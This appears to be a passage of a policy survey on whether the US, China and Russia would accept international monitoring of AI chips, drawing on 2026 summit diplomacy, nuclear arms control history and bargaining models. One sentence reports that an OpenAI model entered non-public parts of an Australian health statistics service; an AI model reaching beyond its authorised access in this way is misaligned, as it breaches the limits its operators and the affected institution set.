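# Would the great powers accept monitoring of AI compute? The published assessments

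## What compute monitoring would require and what governments have agreed so far

Compute monitoring is any arrangement by which one state, or an international body, checks how many AI chips another state has or how that state uses them. "Compute" means the computing power, supplied mainly by specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run AI models. Many proposals for international limits on advanced AI rely on such monitoring. If the United States and China agreed to cap the size of training runs, for instance, each would want a way to tell whether the other kept to the cap. Arms control specialists use the term "verification" for checking whether the parties to an agreement are complying with it.

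Academics, think tanks, former officials and forecasters have published assessments of whether the United States, China and Russia would accept any form of AI compute monitoring, which is a separate question from whether it would work technically. None of the three governments has publicly agreed to let others monitor its AI chips, so these assessments are all predictions.

### Why the proposals aim at chips

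The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists whose views are not necessarily the UN's, explains why checking the AI model itself, the obvious approach, does not work yet. Even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and the techniques for looking inside a model do not yet let outsiders verify those properties.

Compute is easier to control than algorithms or datasets, which anyone can copy, because chips are physical objects that a state can count or withhold. Frontier models need a great deal of compute, and by the Board's figures the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The chips sit in large clusters that are hard to hide. Production is also concentrated in few firms, and TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

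The Board also lists ways to evade monitoring. A developer can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction, and smugglers can divert or tamper with chips before anyone installs them. The concentration of manufacturing may also not last. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it may buy under licence, as it tried to build up its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought the Chinese were probably many years behind. If China catches up, outsiders will no longer be able to count its chips at a foreign factory, and monitoring will depend far more on what China agrees to show.

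### Five degrees of intrusion

"Monitoring" covers measures that ask very different things of a government. The table runs from the least access to the most.

| Measure | Example | What the monitored state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring chip numbers | Once a year a government hands over a list of its large data centres, with the number of AI chips in each | A figure, which the other side cannot check from the list alone |
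| Remote observation | A satellite photographs a data-centre campus, and analysts estimate its power use from the cooling plant | Nothing, unless it has promised not to conceal the site |
| Chip location reports | A chip answers a signed query, and the delay in its answer limits how far away it can be | The rough whereabouts of each reporting chip |
| Inspection visits | Foreign inspectors walk through a hall and compare serial numbers on the racks with the declared list | Physical access to the building |
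| Continuous monitoring of workloads | Tamper-detecting meters on power and network links report around the clock on how hard the chips are working and how much they communicate | A running record of activity inside |

This order is only a rough guide to what a government will mind. Remote observation needs no consent, so a prediction that China would "accept" satellite observation is not very informative. States have long watched each other with satellites and other remote tools, which arms control treaties call national technical means. Chip-level monitoring relies on features in or attached to the chip, such as location reporting or a signed record of its work. Facility monitoring covers the data centre as a whole, using inspectors, cameras, network taps and power measurements. Visits to a facility by foreign or international inspectors under agreed rules are usually called on-site inspections.

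Monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that an enemy could exploit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks this transparency-security trade-off is most acute where basic facts, such as location or computing capacity, give away other strategic information. The order of the measures in the table may therefore not match how much each one reveals. A full list of sites with chip counts requires no visits or sensors, but it could show a rival what to strike or sabotage, while a meter that reports only power use might reveal less.

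The Board suggests several remedies, including data centres that the parties build and secure jointly, and future chips that could prove one fact about a computation while keeping the rest private. Experts disagree widely about whether such chips could work between states, and the Board records estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. A government that agrees to "verification" in general may therefore be agreeing to something nobody can build yet.

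### What counts as acceptance

Acceptance is a state's consent to be monitored, and it comes in four stages: endorsement in principle, signature, ratification and continued compliance. A state can complete one stage and fail at a later one, as happened with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. President Clinton was the first leader to sign it, in September 1996, but the US Senate voted it down three years later. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. The claim that China would accept compute monitoring could refer to any of the four stages, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the next.

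The published assessments also differ in kind. Most are argued judgements, in which a scholar or former official reasons from history, interests or theory to a conclusion. Readers can inspect the reasoning, but the claims are often too vague to be judged right or wrong later. A negotiated statement is a text that people from rival states have all endorsed, often in Track II talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts and former officials whose statements do not bind governments. Such a text shows that the participants could accept its wording. How much it reveals about their governments depends on who they were and whom they had consulted. A stated probability attaches a number to an event, ideally one with a clear definition and a deadline. It can be scored later, but the number alone gives no reason to believe it.

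An assessment of any kind is only as useful as its account of which state would accept which measure, under what condition, and on what evidence. The argument often depends mostly on the condition. Some authors expect consent only after a crisis. Others expect it under near-parity, where rivals' capabilities are close enough that neither expects a lasting lead, or after a demonstrated danger, meaning a publicly established event or test result which shows that an AI system can cause serious harm. A conditional claim is little help in judging how likely monitoring is without an estimate of how likely the condition is.

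### The official record to November 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At the May summit in Beijing, the two governments unveiled a framework for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun later described exchanges with the US on AI as integral to that vision.

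The AI talks began in September during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led them, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue gets under way"). Both men handle economic policy. The published accounts of these talks mention no arms control negotiators, though inspecting data centres would eventually require some.

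After Xi's state visit later that month, both governments issued statements. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two countries to communicate about incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and notes that the fact sheet does not define "incident". The one-page Chinese statement gave little detail but also provided for an incident mechanism and a further AI dialogue in November, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

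Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that there was still no public account of who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what either side should do on receiving one. It is unclear, for example, whether the channel would cover an event like the one in June, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. Even a well-run channel would fall short of monitoring, because each government would decide what to tell the other, and the other would have no agreed way to check.

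The two governments also disagree about who should govern AI. Guo said that China wants the UN to be the main channel, though that is not an offer to admit UN inspectors. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His statement makes it harder to imagine this administration letting an international body do the monitoring. That leaves the two rivals to check each other directly, which would probably be more awkward for both.

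Trump's remarks mostly suggest that he opposes restraint. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he added that "we have to watch it". On 20 November he said that only older chips should go to China, that he would be content to sell none, and that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

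At the same press conference, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for him and reports that no details followed. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) also quotes him as saying "Whoever wins SI wins". In the same article, the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan suggests that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. If Cui is right, joint measures are likely to place little burden on the United States as the leader, and are unlikely to include thorough inspection of American data centres.

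The joint guardrails followed the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed there that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. This is the most specific commitment on AI from the three meetings, but its standing is uncertain. VOA reports that it appeared in no written statement. Xi did call for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death"), on the Czech site Centrum.cz. President Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in November 2024,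 according to the same article, that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice. Compute monitoring would help little here, because a count of chips cannot show whether an officer approved a strike.

Chips remained a point of conflict throughout. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued new rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips, to make it harder for Chinese firms to rent abroad the chips they are barred from buying. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rules, which took effect on the day the presidents met. Any proposal to monitor Chinese compute would come during this dispute, from a government already using its control over chips to hold China back.

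The second round of the AI dialogue was due in the same month. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that China's public summary listed neither item and that the governments had not announced a date. UDN gives 27 November as the confirmed date. Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?") proposed on 24 November that the dialogue discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It remains unconfirmed whether the delegations met on the 27th, and with what result.

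Russia is not part of this bilateral dialogue. KJZZ reports that Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for the three leaders' first meeting, but they agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks.

No official text in this record, as reported, provides for compute monitoring. The AI provisions of the September statements cover only a dialogue and an incident channel, and the Shenzhen understanding has no published text. Even an exchange of chip numbers, the first row of the table, is not among the agreed measures or on the agenda that Bessent described. Trump's "joint guardrails" might one day include such a measure, but so far they are only an endorsement in principle of unspecified rules. Neither president has publicly linked them to inspecting the other country's chips.

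## The nuclear arms control record and the 2023 study built on it

There is no official text on compute monitoring, so people who predict how governments would react to it tend to argue from earlier weapons, above all nuclear ones. Washington and Moscow negotiated for decades over how much each could see of the other's arsenal, and the record includes refusals as well as treaties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) appears to be the first close study of what this record implies for verifying compliance with rules on AI. Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University, did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team.

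Baker claims that, after certain preparations, the foreseeable obstacles to verifying rules on large-scale AI training would mostly be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. The preparations are large. Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them, and governments would have to set up a limited monitoring system early, with powers they could widen later. Baker does not forecast that any state would consent.

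### Three kinds of nuclear agreement

Nonproliferation treaties commit states without nuclear weapons never to make them. The main one, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, requires these states to declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check these declarations by counting, weighing, sampling and filming. Arms limitation treaties between Washington and Moscow cap missiles, bombers or warheads. Under the early ones, each side watched the other by satellite, and most later ones added data exchanges and visits to declared bases. Test bans forbid some or all nuclear explosions, and governments check compliance mainly with distant sensors that detect shock waves and radioactive particles.

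Much of this evidence has little bearing on great powers. The NPT does not require the United States, Russia, China or the other two recognised nuclear powers to accept inspection. Baker reports that nuclear powers volunteered their commercial plants for inspection to calm fears that it would put other countries' nuclear industries at a disadvantage. Distant sensors require little from the state they monitor. Rival great powers let each other's inspectors into military sites mainly under the later US-Soviet treaties.

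Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used system of each kind. But IAEA inspectors working under the older, weaker agreements, which covered only declared sites, missed secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

Baker lists mostly practical similarities between nuclear arms control and AI. Chips, like uranium, have legitimate uses and sit in facilities full of secrets. Rules would have to bind companies as well as governments, a determined state might invest heavily in cheating, and a verified inventory would give inspectors somewhere to start. He also lists differences. Governments negotiated nuclear verification after they had seen what the weapons did, whereas some AI risks were still speculative when he wrote. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can detect, and AI training has no obvious equivalent. But chip production is far more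 concentrated than the nuclear supply chain, which should make verification easier.

### Cost, delay and secrecy

Baker's cost estimates depend on random sampling. Suppose a cheat needs M illicit chips out of a total of N. The chance that one random check misses them is 1 − M/N, and the chance that n checks all miss them is (1 − M/N) to the power n. To catch the cheat with probability p, inspectors therefore need

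n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N).

Baker assumes 2.5 billion relevant chips, a deliberately high figure, and a violation that uses 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. To have a 90% chance of detecting it, inspectors would have to check 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year. He estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 inventory items a year and verifies another 25,000 seals, so chip inspectors would make between about a third and three and a half times as many checks as the IAEA.

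Baker also estimates the economic output lost to inspections. Nuclear energy sales make up about 0.4% of world output, so if each plant loses two days a year to inspections, the loss is 0.002% of world output. For AI he gets 0.006%, even on the extreme assumptions that AI chips account for the entire world economy and that checking one chip idles a hundred for a day. Baker warns that these figures are very rough, but they suggest that money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

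The formula covers only chips that inspectors can sample. If a state hides a whole data centre, sampling at declared sites will not find it, which is how the older IAEA system failed. Baker therefore adds other measures, including satellites, monitoring at chip factories and "challenge inspections", or visits to suspect places that the state has not declared. Governments would have to concede far more under these measures than under a serial-number check.

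The comparison with the IAEA also leaves out a political difference, which is that most of the agency's inspections take place in states without nuclear weapons. In their own treaties, Washington and Moscow accepted annual quotas of between 10 and 28 inspections. Sending foreign inspectors to fifty American data centres once a year would cost little, but it would exceed the quota in any of those treaties and require the United States to grant new access.

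Baker worries that if governments delay monitoring AI, they would have neither precedents nor legal powers to build on. The IAEA began by inspecting research reactors and extended its inspections to all declared nuclear facilities during the 1960s. It got much stronger powers to look for hidden facilities only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the victors discovered that Iraq had come close to a bomb, partly in buildings next to those inspectors visited. IAEA members could adopt some changes, such as new inspection equipment, by majority vote, but wider access needed ratification in each state, took years longer and still does not apply everywhere. Baker therefore wants a modest AI monitoring system in place before a crisis, with room to grow.

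Inspectors can also take a long time to reach a conclusion. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states under its strongest agreements had hidden nuclear activity. Google's PaLM, a large language model that Baker cites, took about two months to train. An inspectorate working at the IAEA's pace might not reach a conclusion until long after a forbidden model was in use.

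Baker's most striking historical evidence concerns secrecy. The superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under the New START treaty of 2010, crews opened the front ends of missiles for inspectors but draped a soft cover over the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without learning their design. Baker argues that if states managed that, it need not be impossible for them to disclose the location of a data centre or allow an inspector near sensitive equipment.

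The cover worked because the treaty limited something inspectors could count. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can independently validate, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. This is a serious objection to treaties about what a model may do, but it matters less for a cap on the number of chips. Rules on training fall somewhere in between, and Baker concedes that nuclear arms control offers no obvious precedent for verifying what software or computing hardware is doing.

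In his one direct judgement about willingness, Baker wrote in 2023 that states are likely less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security tends to be a relatively low priority. He added that the gap might narrow as the risks become more pressing. Presidents have since discussed AI at summits, but have not agreed on monitoring. Baker's best historical support for the idea that alarm makes states more willing to accept verification is the IAEA's reform after Iraq, but most of the burden of that reform fell on states without nuclear weapons.

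### What a study of concluded treaties leaves out

Anyone who studies only concluded treaties will overestimate how readily states accept inspection, because the sample leaves out the talks that failed. In a hypothetical set of twenty negotiations where secrecy became an obstacle, fifteen collapse over it and five end in treaties. A historian who reads only the five treaties will conclude that negotiators always solved the secrecy problem, when they solved it in a quarter of the negotiations.

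Baker's central term, "manageable", has this bias built in. He calls a difficulty manageable if some nuclear verification system faced a similar or greater one and states still adopted the system, with success. A single success meets this definition, however many other attempts failed.

He covers some failures, describing weak systems at length and reporting that the Soviet Union turned down inspections in the early 1970s. He says that he is leaving aside other reasons why talks collapse, such as partisan obstruction and lack of political will. That limit is reasonable for a study of whether verification could work, but readers who want to know whether Washington or Beijing would consent need the cases he omits.

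*Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American defence research organisation CNA, includes some negotiations that a review of treaties would leave out because they produced no treaty. In one case, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a permanent ban on nuclear tests while observing a moratorium that lasted nearly three years. Technical doubts about verification persisted throughout the talks, and Moscow resumed testing in September 1961.

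The detection record has a similar problem, because states can choose whether to adopt the IAEA's stronger inspections, and a government with a secret weapons programme has good reason to decline. The absence of known major failures may therefore partly reflect which states signed up. Baker himself describes the stronger system as nearly untested against secret weapons work.

The treaties show that great powers can accept inspection, but not how often they do or what persuades them. Writers on AI usually say that a demonstrated danger, a crisis, near-parity or new leaders would change minds. These claims can be tested by looking at occasions when the condition was present and checking whether the powers then consented to inspection.

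### A demonstrated danger: the Baruch Plan of 1946

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 clearly showed the danger of the atomic bomb. Ten months later the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, examine why the attempt failed, with later technologies such as AI in mind.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to a United Nations commission in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States revealed nothing comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a kind of hidden American veto, since Washington could have collected the information and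 then gone no further.

Within days, Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order on behalf of the Soviet Union. Under his proposal, states would destroy all their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would punish violations under its own laws. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

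Zaidi and Dafoe think that any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the plan. One was the transparency-security trade-off. The American military wanted to know enough about Soviet progress to avoid a surprise, but inspectors who learned that much would also have located the targets for an attack. Soviet leaders had reason to fear an attack, because American generals and commentators were openly discussing a preventive strike. The United States was also keeping secret how few bombs it had, which was 13 at the end of 1947.

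Zaidi and Dafoe do find that a shocking technology and a sense of political rupture can turn radical proposals into official policy. In this survey's terms, the bomb produced only endorsement in principle. They list parity among the changes that might have produced a different result, but class it as a distant counterfactual, alongside Stalin's early death and a successful American strike. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

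The order of disclosures may be the most useful part of this history for AI. The United States leads in advanced chips, as it once led in nuclear weapons, and a plan that began with a full Chinese inventory would put China in roughly the position the Soviet Union was in in 1946. Henry Wallace, then the US commerce secretary, complained that the United States was asking the Soviets to show their only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium supplies, before it decided whether to go on playing.

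### A crisis: the test-ban talks of 1962–63

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came during a long argument about inspections. The United States and Britain wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but they also wanted a yearly quota of visits to the sites of suspicious tremors, because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Moscow saw the visits as an opportunity for spying.

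Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December that the end of the crisis made it possible to settle the simpler question of tests, and he accepted the principle of on-site inspection. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, welcomed this but disputed Khrushchev's belief that an American negotiator had suggested two to four inspections a year. Kennedy replied that the negotiator had said eight to ten, already down from twelve to twenty, and that he had hoped for a matching Soviet move. Khrushchev answered in January that inspection was not really necessary and that he was offering two or three only for the sake of agreement.

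The table lists this exchange alongside the earlier and later figures from Time's *world test ban chronology* and an April 1963 newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past).

| Date | Inspections a year that the West sought | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
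| April 1963 | About 4 (reportedly 30 over seven years) | 2 or 3, with hints of withdrawal |
| July 1963 | None, under a narrower ban | None |

The crisis seems to have had some effect, since Khrushchev went from refusing all inspections to offering a few. But he offered no more than he had in 1960. The West made most of the concessions after that, and the two sides still failed to agree when they were only one or two inspections a year apart.

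On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators in Moscow that he would allow no inspection, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, an official American account. The negotiators settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the parties could monitor from a distance. They signed it on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October. Underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors, remained legal. A US-Soviet treaty that allowed inspection of underground explosions for peaceful purposes was not fully ratified until 1990.

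Even the link between the missile crisis and the test ban treaty is open to question. Averell Harriman, who led the American team, thought that Khrushchev wanted the ban mainly to isolate China, his rival for leadership of the communist world. If Harriman was right, Khrushchev might have wanted a similar treaty even without the crisis.

The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records disagreement within the Kennedy administration over how many inspections it needed. Technical advice did not settle the number. An article in War on the Rocks applies the episode to compute monitoring and argues that each figure was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same kind of choice over how many data centres to visit. Better sensors might reduce the uncertainty, but someone would still have to decide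 how much to accept.

The episode also raises doubts about predictions that a crisis would bring agreement. Leaders who want a quick result after a crisis can drop any measure that needs intrusive checks. An AI crisis might similarly produce a ban on some conspicuous use of AI without providing access to data centres.

### Parity in 1972, and new leadership in 1986–87

By May 1972, when Nixon and Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements, the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in nuclear forces by most measures. It had roughly 1,600 land-based long-range missiles against 1,054 American ones, while the United States led in bombers and warheads. Neither country expected to gain a decisive advantage soon. Their position resembled the near-parity that some writers on AI regard as the best setting for agreement.

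The agreements capped missile launchers and missile defences. They relied entirely on national technical means for verification, and Baker reports that the Soviets rejected inspections because they feared espionage. Each side did promise not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide from them. Parity made limits acceptable, but the superpowers chose limits they could check without entering each other's territory.

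Fewer limits of this kind are possible for AI. Satellites can be used to count missile silos, but not to determine how many chips a data centre holds or what the chips are used for. A 1972-style agreement might restrict the construction of very large sites, but it could hardly restrict training runs.

The Soviet Union agreed to inspectors fourteen years later, after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. In September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, 35 states agreed on rules for large military exercises in Europe. A state that suspected a violation could demand an inspection, and the suspected state could not refuse. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty followed in December 1987. It banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each side station up to 30 monitors outside one of the other's missile plants to check what left the gates.

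Gorbachev's arrival is the obvious difference between 1972 and 1987, and it is hard to imagine the INF Treaty under Brezhnev. But the Soviet economy was also under strain, the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 had embarrassed a secretive government, and the two sides had fifteen years' experience with weaker agreements. Baker emphasises this gradual build-up, in which the superpowers first tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles and then extended them to long-range ones in 1991.

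New leadership is also a very loose condition. The Soviet Union changed leaders in 1964, 1982 and 1984 without accepting inspectors on its military sites. A forecaster would have to know in advance which new leader would resemble Gorbachev, and many Western officials misjudged Gorbachev himself at the time. Saying that China would accept monitoring under different leadership does not help much unless the author explains what sort of leader would accept it and why one might emerge.

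The 1987 talks also exposed American reluctance to be inspected. The United States had called for inspections almost anywhere at short notice. When the Soviets began to accept the idea, Washington scaled back its own proposal, partly because its intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet visitors. A government can comfortably demand intrusive inspections while it expects the other side to refuse, so any future American calls for strict AI verification may be weak evidence that the United States would accept it.

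### Refusals in Washington and Beijing

The United States gave its clearest refusal of inspections over biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but has no inspection system, and from 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add one. Under the draft, members would declare relevant facilities, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001, saying that it would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

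The biological case resembles AI more closely than the missile case does. Private companies led the field, the same equipment served medicine and weapons, and commercial secrets were very valuable. The United States was also ahead and had the most to expose. All this applies to American AI companies today. Baker's count of agreements with verification requirements omits the protocol because it never came into being, which is a good example of the bias in studying only successes.

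China's best-known refusal came in 2019 and 2020, when the first Trump administration pressed it to join the US-Russian nuclear arms talks. China then had about 320 warheads, and the United States about 5,800. Fu Cong, a senior Chinese arms control official, said China would be happy to take part as soon as the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. When Trump returned to the idea in August 2025, Beijing called it neither reasonable nor realistic, although China's arsenal had grown to around 600 warheads. The agreement in Shenzhen to keep discussing nuclear risks is a small step away from this position.

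Beijing could make the same argument about compute. If it has fewer advanced chips than the United States, it can say that the leader should cut first, or that an inventory would only show Washington how far behind China is. This argument would weaken as China caught up, but SALT I suggests that parity might not remove the objection to inspectors.

China has nevertheless accepted inspection elsewhere. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have since visited hundreds of times. This is good evidence that China does not refuse foreign inspectors on principle.

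The Chemical Weapons Convention offered China favourable terms. It imposed the same rules on every member and had a multilateral body, rather than a rival state, carry out inspections. Membership protected China's chemical trade and obliged Japan to destroy the chemical weapons it had abandoned on Chinese soil. China's security did not depend on hiding its chemical plants, whereas the survival of a small nuclear force may depend on hiding its missiles. Compute monitoring could also have equal rules and an international inspectorate, which would suit China's preference for the UN. These precedents do not show whether China's leaders would regard data centres as more like chemical plants or more like missile bases.

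Chemical weapons inspections have also mostly been routine visits to declared sites. OPCW members may demand challenge inspections, but none has ever done so. Uppsala University (2026) published a proposal for an AI inspectorate modelled partly on the OPCW, which says that such inspections have historically gone unused when the violator has a great-power patron. It suggests that unusual patterns of computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to accuse another.

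An automatic trigger might solve the enforcement problem but make consent harder to obtain. A government that accepts ordinary challenge inspections can expect diplomacy to protect it, and an automatic trigger would remove that protection. Even for chemical weapons, the United States wrote its own protection into law. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its 1998 implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

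### Russia

No published assessment appears to be devoted to whether Russia would accept compute monitoring, though one may exist in Russian or in a specialist outlet. Russian officials and scholars who discuss AI diplomacy mostly address other topics.

Russia's foreign ministry's priorities in December 2025 were cooperation to reduce digital inequality and the UN's new AI bodies, according to Interfax's *Russia for mutually profitable cooperation with foreign countries in AI sphere* (2025). Putin has warned against a Western monopoly in AI, according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"*. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition* (Pomozova and Litvak, 2025), by two scholars at Moscow universities, treats even AI ethics as a field of rivalry between states. These sources suggest that Russia prefers UN forums and is suspicious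 of rules that favour the leaders in AI, but they do not show how it would respond to inspections.

Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* describes a category of "trusted" models that would undergo security checks by the federal authorities responsible for information protection and technical intelligence. These agencies seem unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors. But the draft is weak evidence of how Russia would respond to international monitoring, because it concerns domestic oversight, and a state can run strict checks of its own while also admitting international ones, as many do at nuclear plants.

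Without direct evidence, the Soviet record can serve as a substitute for a few purposes. It shows that fear of espionage was a lasting Soviet objection to inspections, but that Moscow could set it aside when inspections were reciprocal and had detailed limits on where visitors went. Russian officials also have decades of practice with quotas, escorts and notification rules, which would help if they ever wanted an agreement.

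The nuclear record is a poor guide to Russia's interests in AI, because the Soviet Union negotiated its major nuclear treaties as an equal and Russia has no such standing in AI. The Atlantic Council reports that a senior executive of Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops AI for export, conceded that its first systems for foreign buyers might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign models. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Western sanctions and domestic repression have held back Russia's technology sector. The sector's most successful businesses now operate abroad, including Nebius, a Netherlands-based firm that sells AI computing power to Microsoft.

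Russia's position in AI is therefore closer to the Soviet position in 1946 than in 1972 or 1987. It is behind, and an inventory of its chips might mostly expose its weakness. But it would also have less to reveal than the leaders, and it might gain from seeing inside American and Chinese facilities. The Soviet precedents do not show which consideration would prevail.

Recent behaviour gives reason for caution about continued compliance, the last stage of acceptance. The United States accused Russia of secretly developing a missile that broke the INF Treaty, and left the treaty in 2019. Russia stopped American inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine. An AI agreement with Russia would have to survive disputes unrelated to AI.

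The United States and China could probably begin without Russia, since each needs limits on the other's compute more than on Russia's. They would need Russia later, because a party could hide chips there, and because Russia could veto enforcement if it ran through the UN Security Council, as it does for nuclear violations that the IAEA reports.

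## Political science models of when rivals accept inspection

Fear of spying recurs throughout the nuclear record. It was behind Moscow's objections to inspectors in the test-ban talks of the early 1960s and part of Washington's reason for scaling back its own inspection proposal before the INF Treaty. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) builds a general theory on this fear, with a mathematical model and historical tests. The paper does not discuss AI, but other political scientists have since used its reasoning to predict how governments would treat AI.

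### Enough monitoring, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman ask why governments so often refuse inspections that could help them avoid an arms race. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could in principle negotiate the settlement that an arms race would produce and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each expects the other to cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a government that wants to prove it is not arming can let the other side inspect.

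Their answer is that inspectors can learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a base for banned weapons may also notice how to attack it. Monitoring must therefore catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, the rivals cannot make a deal, even if both want one.

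A small example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. A state values mutual limits on AI training at 30 points, and it loses 100 points if its rival gets away with cheating. More intrusive monitoring makes undetected cheating less likely but exposes more of the state's own secrets. If inspection visits leave a 20% chance that the rival gets away with cheating, and the state loses 5 points from mild exposure of its secrets, its net gain is 30 − (20% × 100) − 5 = 5 points.

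| Monitoring | Chance that the rival gets away with cheating | Exposure loss, mild case | Exposure loss, severe case | Net value, mild case | Net value, severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of chip counts | 50% | 0 | 5 | −20 | −25 |
| Inspection visits | 20% | 5 | 15 | +5 | −5 |
| Continuous monitoring | 5% | 10 | 40 | +15 | −15 |

In the mild case, the state should accept visits or, better, continuous monitoring. In the severe case, it should refuse every monitoring arrangement offered, although it would still like the limits. Its rival makes the same calculation, and both must benefit for there to be an agreement.

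The example treats the chance of cheating as fixed. In Coe and Vaynman's model it depends on the monitoring, because a state will not cheat if it expects to lose by it. In each period, one state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to try to arm. The other can offer it concessions, or respond with something costly such as an attack or an arms build-up. With their notation slightly simplified, the first state will not cheat in secret if

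δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

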